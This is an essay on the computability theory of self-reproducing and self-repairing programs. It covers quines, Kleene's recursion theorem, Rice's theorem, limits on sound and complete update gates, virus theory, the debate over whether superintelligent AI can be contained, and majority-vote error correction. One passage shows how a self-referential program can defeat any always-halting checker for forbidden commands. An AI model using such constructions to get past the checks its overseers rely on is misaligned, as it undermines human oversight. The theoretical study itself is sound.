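# Self-Reproducing and Self-Repairing AI Programs: What Can Be Guaranteed When Their Code Changes

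## How a program can use its own code

A self-reproducing program is one that can produce a complete copy of its own code. Some programs also alter the copy, or repair a faulty one, before transferring control to it. This family includes compilers that translate their own source code, computer viruses, updaters that overwrite their own files, and AI agents with write access to the software they run on.

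Someone usually has to vouch for such a program, for example the engineer who signs off a release or the operator who leaves it running overnight. That person can inspect the current program, but it is harder to tell whether its successor, the program that results when the current one copies, rewrites or repairs itself, will still do what it should.

Four kinds of event can produce a successor. Copying reproduces the text, ideally without changes. Random damage alters characters regardless of their function, as when a disk error flips a bit. Deliberate modification replaces part of the text to change or improve what the program does. Repair alters a faulty text to restore behaviour the program has lost. Judging any of these requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do.

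The theory relevant to such judgements dates from the 1930s, before there were computers. The two results that matter most here are that any program can obtain its own complete text, and that no program can work out how every text it might receive will behave when run.

### Programs as numbered texts

A program is a finite text. One can list all the texts of a programming language, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Logicians call a program's position in this list its index. The index is a number, so it can be given as input to another program, or to the program itself. For most purposes the text and the index are interchangeable.

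Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, writes ⟦p⟧ for the function that program p computes, so ⟦p⟧(x) is the output of p on input x. Because a program may run forever on some inputs, ⟦p⟧ is a partial computable function, which may be undefined on some inputs. A total program halts on every input. Two programs p and q compute the same function, written ⟦p⟧ ≃ ⟦q⟧, when on each input they either both run forever or both halt with the same output.

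Many different texts compute the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* points out that a programmer can endlessly pad a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it again. Every computable function therefore has infinitely many programs, so it matters whether a property belongs to the function or to the text. "Outputs 0 on every input" is an extensional property, which means it depends only on what the program computes. If one program has it, every program for the same function has it too. "Contains the letter q" is a textual property, and a rewrite can remove it without changing the program's behaviour.

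Running time is part of a program's behaviour in the everyday sense, but a property such as halting on input 7 within 1,000 steps is not extensional, because adding useless steps can push a program over the limit without changing its output.

A question about programs is decidable if some total program answers it correctly in every case. For example, a total program can check whether a given program's text contains the letter q by scanning the text. It can also check whether the given program halts on input 7 within 1,000 steps by running it for up to 1,000 steps.

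### What no checker can decide

Without the 1,000-step limit, the question is whether program p ever halts on input x. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing first formulated for his machines. No total program answers it correctly for every p and x, and the proof is short.

No program can decide, for every program p and input x, whether p halts on x. To see why, suppose there were a program H that always halts and, given the pair (p, x), outputs 1 if p halts on x and 0 if it does not. We could then use H to build a program D that takes a program p as input and runs H on (p, p). D halts if H outputs 0 and loops forever if H outputs 1. When D runs on its own code, it therefore halts if H outputs 0 for (D, D) and loops forever if H outputs 1. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

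If p halts on x, running it for long enough will reveal this, but no procedure reliably detects when p will run forever on x.

The difficulty extends beyond halting to nearly everything one would like to know about a program. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether a program outputs 0 on every input. Given any program e and input x, write a new program P that ignores its own input, runs e on x, and then outputs 0 if that run finishes. P outputs 0 on every input exactly when e halts on x. A total program that could decide whether any given program always outputs 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

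Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. Let I be a set of programs that meets two conditions:

- I is extensional: if p is in I and ⟦p⟧ ≃ ⟦q⟧, then q is in I.
- I is non-trivial: at least one program is in I and at least one is not.

Then no total program decides which programs are in I. For example, according to the encyclopedia, no total program can decide whether a program always returns an output or whether it correctly computes addition.

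The theorem needs both conditions. Without the first, the set of programs that contain the letter q would be a counterexample, and without the second, so would the set of all programs, where the answer is always yes. The theorem also requires a general-purpose language, one that has a program for every partial computable function. Jones describes a tiny language with assignments and list operations but no tests or loops. Every program in it halts, so the answer to the halting question for that language is always yes.

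Rice's theorem also allows proofs about individual programs, such as a proof that a particular sorting program is correct. It rules out a single automatic procedure that gets the right answer for every program, which somebody might want for checking a program that keeps rewriting itself.

### A program that prints itself

To copy itself without help, a program has to get its own text. It could open its own source file, but then it depends on a file outside itself, which programmers regard as cheating. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. It is named after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied indirect self-reference.

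A program cannot print its own code just by putting its whole text inside a print statement, because the program would be longer than its output. In Python, for any text X, the program `print('X')` prints X and is nine characters longer than X. For the output to match the program, X would have to be nine characters longer than itself. Nesting print statements does not help, because the output always lacks the outermost one.

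The way out is to use one piece of stored text twice. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives this example in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a 20-character string under the name `s`. The string consists of `s = %r`, a line break (typed as `\n`) and `print(s %% s)`. The second line evaluates `s % s`. In Python, the percent sign inserts the value on its right into the gaps in the template string on its left, and here both are the same string.

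Python works through the template from left to right. It keeps the characters `s = ` as they are. At `%r` it inserts the value in the form a programmer would type it, with quotation marks around it and the line break spelled out as `\n`, which takes 23 characters. It keeps the real line break that follows. In the last part it turns the double sign `%%` into a single one, which gives `print(s % s)`. The result is 40 characters long and matches the program's two lines character for character. (The print command adds a final line break, so the source file must end with one too.)

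Python uses the string both as instructions, by following it as a template, and as data, by inserting a quoted but otherwise unchanged copy into that template. This is how a string of 20 characters can specify a text of 40. John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, devised in the 1940s, uses its stored description in the same two ways.

Printing is only one of the things a program can do with its text once it has it. A small change to the example keeps the text in a variable:

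```
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint(len(t))'
t = s % s
print(len(t))
```

After the second line, t holds the program's full three-line text, and the third line prints its length, 63. A programmer could replace the third line and its counterpart inside the string with almost any other code, such as code that sends t to another computer, compares it with a stored original, or changes some of its characters and runs the result. The string s is the program's self-description, the stored data from which it can rebuild its whole text.

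### The recursion theorem

The Python example relies on `%r`, a convenient feature of the language that adds quotation marks. The recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, shows that such a feature isn't necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*, Kleene stated and proved the theorem with little explanation, at the end of a section of a paper on notations for infinite ordinal numbers. *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory* (2024) traces the idea to the lambda calculus, a formal system for defining functions, where Kleene found the fixed point that he later translated into the theorem.

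The proof needs one tool, the s-m-n theorem, also Kleene's. In its simplest case, it provides a total program s that takes a program p with two inputs, together with a value a for the first of them, and outputs the text of a program with one input such that

⟦s(p, a)⟧(y) ≃ ⟦p⟧(a, y) for every y.

In the name "s-m-n theorem", m is the number of inputs that are fixed and n is the number left open. In Jones's example, a program p begins with "read q, d". The procedure s fixes q at a given value by deleting q from the list of inputs and inserting a line that assigns the value to q. Because s only edits the text of p and never runs it, s always halts, even if the program it writes does not.

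The recursion theorem can now be stated, in the form due to Hartley Rogers. Let f be any total computable transformation of programs: a procedure that takes a program's text and always returns the text of some program. Then there is a program n with

⟦n⟧ ≃ ⟦f(n)⟧.

In words, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. The proof constructs n in three steps.

1. For each program u, let d(u) be the text of the following program: "On input y, run u on input u. If that run halts with an output w, run program w on input y." By the s-m-n theorem, d is total, since producing this text only requires inserting u into a fixed frame. When u runs forever on u, d(u) is still a perfectly good text, of a program that never halts. When u halts on u with output w, d(u) behaves like w.

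2. Let v be an index of f after d, that is, a program that takes x, computes d(x), applies f to the result and outputs f(d(x)). Both d and f always halt, so v does too.

3. Let n = d(v). By the definition of d, this program begins by running v on input v. That run halts, and its output is f(d(v)). The program then runs f(d(v)) on whatever input y it received. So d(v) behaves like f(d(v)), which is to say that ⟦n⟧ ≃ ⟦f(n)⟧.

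The procedure d does not depend on f, v comes from f and d, and n comes from d and v, so the construction is not circular.

The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the logician Robert Soare's remark that the proof is "best visualized as a diagonal argument that fails". The argument uses an infinite table with a row for each program u and a column for each input x. Each cell holds the function computed by the program that u outputs on x, or the function that is undefined everywhere if u runs forever on x. The diagonal cells, where the row and column numbers match, hold the functions computed by programs d(0), d(1), d(2) and so on. In the proof about halting, altering the diagonal produces something that cannot be in the table. Here the altered diagonal is row v of the table, whose cells hold the functions computed by f(d(0)), f(d(1)) and so on. Row v crosses the diagonal in column v. That cell holds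 the function computed by d(v), because it lies on the diagonal, and the function computed by f(d(v)), because it lies in row v, so the two functions are the same.

The theorem guarantees that some program computes the same function as its transformed version, but the two programs' texts may differ. Higuchi illustrates this with the transformation that adds 1 to a program's number. No number equals itself plus one, but the theorem still gives an n for which programs n and n + 1 compute the same function.

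### How a program obtains its own text

The form closer to Kleene's own statement follows in one line. Let p be any program with two inputs, and think of the first input as a place for some program's text. The s-m-n theorem turns p into a transformation, f(x) = s(p, x). Apply the recursion theorem to f, and there is a program n with

⟦n⟧(y) ≃ ⟦s(p, n)⟧(y) ≃ ⟦p⟧(n, y) for every y.

So n, given y, does whatever p would do if it received the text of n followed by y. A programmer can write p as if the program's own text were already available, and the theorem supplies a program for which this is true. If p outputs its first input, n is a self-reproducing program. If p compares its two inputs and outputs 1 when they match, n recognises only its own text. *On the Semantics of Intensionality (2016)* emphasises that p can make its behaviour depend on the source text in any way, including ways unrelated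 to the function that the text computes.

A program computes its own text in the first part of its run rather than starting with it, as Fenner (2024) notes in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*. The three-line Python program does this before it reaches its last line. Fenner also gives a version of the theorem in which a program takes p and outputs n, so that the whole construction can run automatically, and a version for two programs, each of which obtains both texts. With the second version, a program and the tool that repairs it could each have a full description of the other.

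When Jones carries out Kleene's construction in the tiny language without tests or loops, the part of the program that rebuilds its own text runs in constant time. Using that text can still be very slow. Jones recounts an experiment in which a program computed factorials by repeatedly interpreting its own text. Computing n! required n levels of an interpreter interpreting itself, and the running time grew exponentially.

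A program's access to its own code also gives a short proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose a total program C decides membership in a set I that is extensional and non-trivial. Pick a program a in I and a program b outside it. Let f(x) be b if C places x in I, and a otherwise. This f is total, so it has a fixed point n. If n is in I, it computes the same function as b, which is outside I. If n is outside I, it computes the same function as a, which is in I. Either case contradicts the assumption that I is extensional. In effect, n obtains its own code, runs C on it, and then behaves like a program of the opposite kind.

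If a vendor sells a checker that supposedly detects every program that could ever output a certain forbidden command, and the checker always halts, anyone with its code can use this construction to write a specific program that it gets wrong. The program runs the checker on itself, then outputs the forbidden command if the verdict is "clean" and does nothing if the verdict is "dangerous". The checker may still be useful on ordinary programs, which need not behave this way. But no improvement can eliminate all its errors as long as it has to accept any program as input and always give a verdict.

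Fenner also uses self-reference to rule out a perfect size optimiser. Suppose a program that always halts could turn any program into a shortest one that computes the same function. We could then write a program R that obtains its own text, applies the optimiser to one program after another until it gets a result M longer than R, and runs M on its input. The search succeeds because there are infinitely many functions and only finitely many short texts. R therefore computes the same function as M but is shorter, which contradicts M being a shortest program for that function. A self-rewriting program can make itself smaller, but no general procedure will always reduce it to the minimum size.

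### Why self-access guarantees nothing about usefulness

The recursion theorem guarantees that a program with a certain relation to its own text exists, but not that the program does anything useful. One of Fenner's exercises describes a program R whose only instruction is to run R on whatever input it receives. By the theorem, R exists and obtains its own text. It then starts a simulation of R on the same input, which starts another, and so on. R therefore never halts on any input.

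The same thing can happen with a transformation that seems to improve programs. Suppose that higher outputs are better, and let f turn any program whose outputs are numbers into one that gives the same output plus 1. By the theorem, there is a program n that behaves exactly like f(n). If n halted on some input with output k, it would also have to output k + 1 on that input, which is impossible. So n never halts on any input, which shows that a fixed point of an improving procedure is not necessarily a program that is as good as it can be.

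The theorem places a modest limit on self-improvement. For any total computable procedure that changes programs, there is a program whose behaviour stays the same, so no such procedure can improve the behaviour of every program. The theorem does not show how often a given procedure fails, or whether it fails on any program that people care about.

The theorem also leaves safety open, because its proof works for every p. It applies equally to a program that obtains its own text to check it for damage and to one that does so to spread. Jones adds that the program n need not be unique for a given p. We cannot tell from a program's ability to reproduce itself whether it or its copy meets a specification.

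### Sound and complete gates

A program that can write its own successor needs a check before adopting it. This check, called a gate, is an automatic procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is.

Neither standard can be applied until "improvement" is defined. One simple definition is that the new program computes the same function as the old one and has shorter text. Under this definition, a gate that accepts a change only if it does nothing but delete comments, the remarks in source code that the computer skips, is sound. Deleting a comment shortens the text and leaves the function unchanged, assuming the program does not read its own source file. The gate is far from complete, because it rejects the removal of a command that can never run.

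A gate that accepts every change that shortens the text is complete, because every improvement, under this definition, makes the text shorter. But it is badly unsound, because it would also accept deleting the one line that performs the program's task.

A gate can be sound by rejecting every change or complete by accepting every change, but no gate can be both for this definition of improvement. Higuchi's always-zero example shows why. For any program e and input x, let P be a program that, on every input, runs e on x and then outputs 0. Let Z be a program that outputs 0 at once on every input, and let P be padded with comments until it is longer than Z. Replacing P with Z is an improvement exactly when the two programs compute the same function, which is exactly when e halts on x. A gate that was both sound and complete would therefore accept the replacement exactly when e halts on x, and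 so would solve the halting problem.

Someone who must vouch for the successor will usually prefer a sound gate, even if it misses some improvements, because a bad change that the gate accepts becomes part of the program and perhaps part of the gate itself. The comment-deleting gate is sound but accepts almost no changes of interest. A sound gate could accept more changes by requiring a formal proof that each one is an improvement. A computer can check such a proof line by line and always finish, but a problem arises when the successor has to rely on a gate of the same kind, because Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

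## Deciding whether a program reproduces itself

A gate needs a definite requirement to check. For a program that makes its own successors, the most basic requirement is that each successor can also reproduce, because the line ends with the first one that cannot. Whether a total program can check this depends on what counts as reproduction, and researchers have used the word in quite different senses.

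### Von Neumann's machine

In the late 1940s von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his view that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He never defined complication exactly, but he was sure the threshold had to do with self-reproduction.

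His imagined machine floats in a large container among a practically unlimited supply of simple parts. It creates no matter. It picks up parts and joins them, so the problem is to find a plan of assembly that ends with a second machine of the same kind. The design has four components:

- a constructor, A, which takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
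- a controller, C, which starts A and B at the right moments
- a description of A, B and C together, written φ(A+B+C) and stored on a tape

The controller first has B make two copies of the description. It then has A build a new A+B+C by following one copy, which A uses up. Finally, it attaches the other copy to the new machine, which it then releases. The offspring has all four components, so it can repeat the cycle.

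The description φ(A+B+C) covers only the three working components, and the offspring gets its tape from the copier, so the description does not need to contain a description of itself, and there is no infinite regress. Zhang and colleagues match the components to the parts of a short Python quine, and the match also fits the two-line quine given earlier. Following the template corresponds to A, the `%r` that inserts the quoted string corresponds to B, `print` corresponds to C, and the string `s` is the description.

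The machine can also carry another component, D, with its own function, as long as the description covers D. Offspring then inherit D, along with any random change to the part of the tape that describes it. Damage to the description of A, B or C tends to produce offspring that cannot reproduce.

### What the surroundings contribute

This one-line Python program also prints its own text:

```
print(open(__file__).read(), end='')
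```

The one-line program opens its own file and prints the contents. It relies on the operating system to store the text and supply it on request. If someone passes the line to Python directly, without saving it in a file, the program stops with an error, while the two-line quine still runs.

In the extreme case, a copy command can duplicate a shopping list, although the list itself does nothing. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases because they require self-reproduction to be independent of other things. A sheet of paper needs a scanner and a printer to be copied, and a file needs an operating system with a copy command. An AI agent that uses such a command to copy a file of model weights also relies on the operating system to do the copying.

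Requiring strict independence, however, would rule out both the two-line quine and von Neumann's machine. The quine needs a Python interpreter, a much longer program that gives `%r` its meaning. Without the interpreter, even a perfect copy of the quine does nothing. Von Neumann's machine needs the parts in the container and the physical laws that hold them together. A claim that something reproduces itself is therefore incomplete without a description of what the surroundings supply.

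The boundary between a program and its surroundings is partly a design choice. Moving an ability into the program makes it less dependent on its surroundings, but the program's description must then cover that ability, so the code for it appears twice. Leaving the ability outside keeps the program small. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Christopher Langton's loops, which are patterns that copy themselves on a grid. They are much simpler than von Neumann's machine because they lack its ability to build any machine described to it.

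### Reproduction that is too easy to count

An empty Python file takes no input and prints its own text, which is nothing. This makes it a quine by the usual definition, but a trivial one. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) give a similar example from physics in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. A drop of red dye spreads its colour through a glass of water, but we would not call the dye a self-replicating organism.

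Cotler and colleagues look for a boundary in cellular automata, the grid worlds in which von Neumann later worked out his design. Each cell is in one of finitely many states, and all cells update together by a fixed rule that depends only on the states of a cell and its neighbours. They say that von Neumann built a non-trivial self-replicator without defining what made it non-trivial. They propose a minimum requirement, the local self-replicating condition. Informally, the automaton must contain a bounded pattern that goes through at least two time steps of activity and gives rise to arbitrarily many copies, each of which goes through the same activity.

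The requirement of two time steps excludes static patterns, such as a spreading patch of colour, but the test is still weak. A patch that flickered between two colours as it spread would seem to pass the informal version, and the three researchers call for stricter conditions that go beyond periodic behaviour. They offer theirs only as a necessary condition, so an automaton that meets it may still do nothing worth calling reproduction. This weakness is an advantage when proving an impossibility result, because an automaton that fails this test also fails every stricter one.

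### Universal computation without reproduction

Some systems can run every computation but cannot support self-reproduction, even though every general-purpose programming language has quines. Cotler and colleagues show this using a definition of what it means for a physical system to compute.

A cellular automaton does not take in programs as text. Someone has to encode a computation as a pattern of cells and later decode the result. If the encoding were allowed to do unlimited work, it could perform the whole computation itself, and the automaton would get the credit. They therefore limit the time that encoding and decoding may take, and distinguish two kinds of universality:

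- An automaton is locally universal if it can run a universal Turing machine, a machine that can simulate every other one, inside a bounded region that grows only as the computation needs more memory.
- An automaton is globally universal if it can simulate every other automaton of the same or lower dimension, across the whole infinite grid, with an encoding that turns each small block of cells into another small block.

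Global universality implies self-replication, because the automaton can simulate one that contains a replicator, but local universality does not imply it. The counterexample starts from a one-dimensional automaton in which several Turing machine heads, the parts that read and write the tape, move along the same row of cells. These heads can exchange information by meeting or by reading what others have written, so the counterexample changes the rules to prevent both. Heads that come close to each other halt at once. Each head also marks every cell it leaves with an arrow pointing in the direction it moved, and any head that enters a cell marked by another halts.

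A single head can still perform any computation on its own stretch of tape, so the automaton is locally universal. But the heads cannot pass anything to one another, and Cotler and colleagues prove that the automaton fails the local self-replicating condition. They compare it to a cell that can read its genes and make proteins from them but cannot copy its DNA. Self-replicators that are also universal computers therefore need an environment that meets a condition stronger than local universality but weaker than global universality. Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with two colours and a very short rule, is locally universal, but nobody knows whether it supports self-replication.

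A quine does only part of what von Neumann's machine does. It prints its own source code, but something else has to turn that code into a second running program. On an ordinary computer, the operating system does this when it starts a new process. In a sandbox that lets a program compute and print but not write files or start processes, a quine still works, but it can't start a second running program.

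### Does changing oneself require a self-description?

Von Neumann's design shows that a stored self-description is enough for reproduction. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a description is also necessary for a program that can change any part of itself. According to their theorem, any finite program that meets two conditions has a body, a stored description of the whole body, and an interpreter that expands the description. The first condition, self-containment, is that the program receives none of its own source code from outside. The second, complete directed self-modification, is that the program can put any new content in any region of its source by computing and carrying out an edit that leaves all other regions unchanged and yields a program with the same capability.

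The proof starts with an edit that changes nothing. The successor's text then equals the program's present text, so a program that can produce this successor can write out its own complete source. But a finite text cannot contain an exact copy of itself as a proper part, because a proper part is shorter than the whole. Since the program gets nothing from outside, it must store its description in another form and expand it when needed.

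Both hypotheses are necessary. The one-line program that reads its own file would be a counterexample without self-containment, and so would a program that cosmic rays alter at random if changes didn't have to be directed, since random changes require no self-knowledge. But the definition of complete directed self-modification lets the program compute its edits from "its current source". Reading that source from memory or disk violates self-containment, because the surroundings supply it. If the program must instead regenerate the source from within, the hypotheses already include most of the conclusion.

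The first step of the proof also assumes that the program writes out each successor in full. Many programs instead change themselves in place. A program running in writable memory can put a new value into cell 500 without reproducing cells 1 to 499. It can make the edit that changes nothing by doing nothing, so it does not need to be able to produce its own text. Zhang and colleagues discuss updates in place elsewhere in their appendix, but this step does not cover them.

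Read literally, the definition is also impossible to satisfy. It permits an edit that replaces the entire source with a program that halts immediately, and that program lacks the original capability. The architecture that Zhang and colleagues propose fails for a second reason. An edit to its body also requires a new description to match, so the other regions do not stay unchanged. A program must still be able to generate its whole text from within if it gets none of that text from outside and writes every successor out in full. This narrower claim is true, but it nearly restates its hypotheses and does not apply to the many programs that open their own source files.

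### Is this program a quine?

Suppose we use the narrowest definition, under which a program reproduces itself only if it is a quine that halts. Can a total program decide, for every text, whether that text is such a quine?

Rice's theorem does not answer this, because it applies only to extensional properties, and being a quine depends on a program's text as well as the function it computes. Adding a comment to the end of the two-line quine gives a program that still prints the original two lines. It computes the same function as the quine but does not print its own text. Of the infinitely many programs that print a given text and halt, at most one is a quine, the one with that text.

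Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls properties that are not extensional "syntactic". Some syntactic properties are decidable, such as having exactly ten internal states, but others are not, so we need a separate argument to determine whether being a quine is decidable.

A reduction from the halting problem shows that no total program can recognise every quine and reject everything else. Let M be any program that takes no input. By the recursion theorem, we can construct a program Q that runs M with its output suppressed and then prints Q's own text. Q is a quine if M halts, but if M runs forever, Q prints nothing and is not a quine. A total program that recognised quines could therefore decide whether M halts by examining Q, which no total program can do for every M.

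The following program uses a search as its M:

```
s = 's = %r\nn = 1\nwhile sum(d for d in range(1, n) if n %% d == 0) != n: n += 2\nprint(s %% s)'
n = 1
while sum(d for d in range(1, n) if n % d == 0) != n: n += 2
print(s % s)
```

The second and third lines search for an odd perfect number, an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. (The number 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 is perfect but even.) The last line prints the program's text. Given unlimited memory, the program is a quine exactly when an odd perfect number exists. Mathematicians have never found one or proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether these four lines reproduce themselves. The self-copying part is the same as in the two-line quine, and the only difficulty is determining whether the program ever reaches the last line.

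As with halting, the question becomes decidable with a time limit, because we can run the program for up to T steps and, if it halts, compare its output with its text. For the program above, the answer is "no" for every limit anyone has been able to try, which means only that the program has not reproduced itself yet.

Without a time limit, a long enough run still confirms every quine. Reproduction on every input is harder to confirm. For any program M, we can write a second program that takes a number y and runs M for y steps. It then prints 0 if M has halted and its own text if not. Every run of this second program finishes, and it reproduces on every input exactly when M never halts. No procedure can reliably confirm that M never halts, so none can reliably confirm that a program reproduces on every input. A time limit on each run does not help, because there are still infinitely many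 inputs to try.

### The theory of computer viruses

The mathematics of computer viruses has had to deal with both the role of the surroundings and the limits of detection. Fred Cohen gave the first formal definition of a virus in the 1980s. *Metamorphism* (Augusto, 2026) restates it in terms of a Turing machine M and a non-empty set V of texts. The pair is viral if, whenever M is in its starting state with its head at the first character of a text in V, M later writes a text from V on a part of the tape that does not overlap the first text.

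The definition applies to a text together with a machine, so the same text can be a virus for one machine and meaningless to another. It also covers sets of texts, because a virus may change as it copies itself. Suppose text a always writes text b, and b always writes a. Neither text reproduces itself directly, but {a, b} is a viral set. Cohen says a virus evolves into another when a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. A virus that always writes an exact copy of itself forms a viral set with one member.

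If two sets are viral for the same machine M, so is their union, because each text in it leads to another member. The union of all viral sets for M is therefore the largest viral set for M. A perfect virus scanner for M would be a total program that decides membership of this set. The quine reduction shows that no such scanner exists when M is a general-purpose machine. A text can make M run some program p and then copy the text, with p confined to a workspace whose contents cannot be mistaken for a program. This text belongs to the largest viral set exactly when p halts, so a perfect scanner would solve the halting problem.

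Leonard Adleman moved the theory from Turing machines to partial computable functions in 1990. *Computer Viruses* (Gladychev, 2019) explains that Adleman treated a virus as a mapping that turns each program into an infected one. Zuo and Zhou later extended this approach to define particular classes of virus, and Bonfante and colleagues gave an alternative definition in which a virus is itself a program. In the later work, the existence of viruses follows from the recursion theorem. The proof represents a computer as a list of data and programs, and uses a function that takes a text x and such a list and replaces every program in the list with x. By the theorem, there is a program e that replaces every program in the list with its own text. The proof does not assume an operating system or the ability to read files.

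Bonfante and colleagues define a virus using a function B, which combines a program v with a program p. The program v is a virus relative to B if running v on p and other inputs has the same result as running B(v, p) on those other inputs. Gladychev shows that B(v, p) cannot always be read as the infected version of p. Suppose p deletes every file and v is a virus that adds its code after the host's. The infected version of p deletes everything first and then has nothing left to infect, whereas v, run by itself, infects every program. Because the two behave differently, the definition describes the virus but does not correctly describe the infected program. Gladychev's framework specifies the virus, its infecting behaviour and the infected program separately.

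The same distinction matters for any program that inserts its code into others, including a legitimate updater. We can't predict what an updated program will do just from what the updater does on its own, because the host's code may run before the inserted code.

Augusto discusses metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their code each time they copy themselves, so that the copies look very different but do the same thing. A scanner that searches for a known text misses them. Augusto claims that one could design such a virus entirely with a van Wijngaarden grammar, a two-level system in which one set of rules generates the rules of another. In that case, according to Augusto, the defence would have to include the Turing machine that decides which texts the grammar produces. But some van Wijngaarden grammars generate sets of texts that no total program can decide, so this machine exists only for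 some grammars. A total program can recognise any finite collection of texts by comparison, so undecidability matters only when the virus has infinitely many possible forms.

### The dispute over harmful AI

None of these definitions includes harm, and Augusto notes that a virus's effects need not be malicious. Someone who vouches for a self-reproducing program will usually care more about harm than copying. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the same kind of reduction to harm. It considers a program R that takes the state of the world D as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain R, a controller would have to block it when it would harm humans and allow it otherwise.

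The proof assumes that a total program can correctly decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D harms humans. It then defines a second program that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and carries out a harmful action if that run finishes. This second program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so the assumed decider would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The argument is the same as the one for quines, with "harm humans" in place of "print itself", and it is valid provided that simulating T is itself harmless.

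The difficulty lies in moving from all programs to one superintelligent program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) observes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues try to make this step by assuming that a superintelligent program can simulate every Turing machine and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. These assumptions are not enough, because a program could simulate any machine it received and then discard the result without ever using the harmful operation. Such a program is universal, and the correct answer for it is "harmless" on every input. The proof relies on this point when it treats the simulation of T as safe.

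Their controller must also block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocked every program would prevent harm, though they object that this would give up the benefits. One that blocked only the programs it could not prove safe would also prevent harm while allowing some harmless programs, like a sound but incomplete gate. They accept that formal verification, which proves that programs have stated properties, works for restricted classes of programs, but they consider those classes too narrow for a superintelligence that has to deal with the whole world. Their theorem does not establish that judgement about usefulness.

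After the reduction, they also invoke Rice's theorem, stating that every non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. This omits the requirement that the property be extensional, meaning that it depends only on what the machine computes and not on how. Fox bases his reply to the 2021 version of their work on this omission. He argues that the properties we want from intelligent machines often depend on how they compute. A machine that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent, however good its answers. A machine might also write secret information on its tape, erase it and then give a harmless output. An observer with access to the tape could read the secret, so two machines with identical outputs can differ in whether they are contained. Rice's theorem does not apply to such properties, and Fox concludes that it remains open whether containment is decidable,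 though he grants that it is undecidable if only outputs matter.

Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but a property outside its scope can still be undecidable, as quines show. Suppose a machine counts as contained if it never writes a secret on its tape, even temporarily, which is a syntactic property, as Fox wants. Consider a machine that runs T on I, using an encoding in which no secret can appear, and then writes a secret if T halts. This machine is contained exactly when T never halts on I. By the direct reduction, containment is therefore undecidable under this version of Fox's definition too, and under any other definition that lets a program postpone a violation until another computation ends.

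Fox suggests that requiring a machine to be fast could make some of these properties decidable, though he does not claim that it must. A time limit does make them decidable for a single run, but not necessarily for a machine that must meet a limit on every input. For example, the program that runs M for y steps on input y can be changed to waste time once M has halted. Whether it always meets a suitable limit then depends on whether M runs forever.

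A developer can avoid these undecidability results by restricting the form a successor may take. For reproduction, the developer could accept only two-line Python programs whose first line assigns a plain string to `s` and whose second line is `print(s % s)`. Computing `s % s` always finishes, so a checker can do it and compare the result with the program's text. The checker will never approve a program that fails to reproduce, but it will reject every quine built in any other way.

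## Keeping copies correct under random damage

A checker that approves a two-line quine approves only that exact text. A computer then has to store the text, send it and write it out again, and any of these steps can change a character. The effect of an error depends on where in the text it occurs.

### Damage to the description and damage to the working code

The two-line quine shows the difference:

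```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string is the self-description, and the second line is the working code that turns it into a copy. If an error changes `print` in the second line to `prant`, Python stops with an error message and prints no copy. If the same error occurs in the string, the program still runs and prints a copy, but that copy has `prant` in both lines and cannot print anything.

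Harmless errors follow the same pattern. An extra space before the last parenthesis of the second line does not affect the output, and the copy lacks the space because Python builds the copy from the string. An extra space at the same place inside the string appears in both lines of the copy. That copy is itself a quine, so every later copy has the space too.

Offspring therefore inherit damage to the description. Damage to the working code may disappear in the next copy, but it may also stop the copying or garble the result. For example, if the last `s` of the quine becomes `5`, the program prints the two lines `s = 5` and `print(s % s)`, which print only 0 when run.

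The offspring of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine inherit damage to its tape. Yinusa and Nehaniv's *Study of inheritable mutations in von Neumann self-reproducing automata* quotes von Neumann's view that self-reproduction includes the ability to undergo inheritable mutations. A program that copies itself by reading its own text has no separate description like the tape, so every character is both working code and material to copy. Its offspring inherit any damage that leaves the copying routine working.

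### Three copies and a vote

Take a description of 10,000 bytes, and suppose that copying changes each byte with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The whole copy is intact with probability

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045.

The average copy has ten wrong bytes, and only about one copy in 22,000 is perfect.

Now let the program store three copies of the description and, at each position, use the byte that at least two of them share. This majority vote can fail at a position only if two or three of the bytes there are wrong, which has probability

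3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

All 10,000 positions come out right with probability of about (1 − 0.000003)^10,000 ≈ 0.97.

This calculation assumes that the voting code is undamaged. If that code is unprotected and 30 bytes long, errors damage it in about 3% of copies, which is as often as the vote over all 10,000 bytes fails. At 100 bytes, errors damage it in nearly 10% of copies. Voting on the voting code would require another voter, so in practice engineers store the voter somewhere much safer than the copies, such as read-only memory.

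Errors in different copies must also be independent. Three copies on one failing disk may all be lost at once, and a faulty copying routine will put the same mistake in all three.

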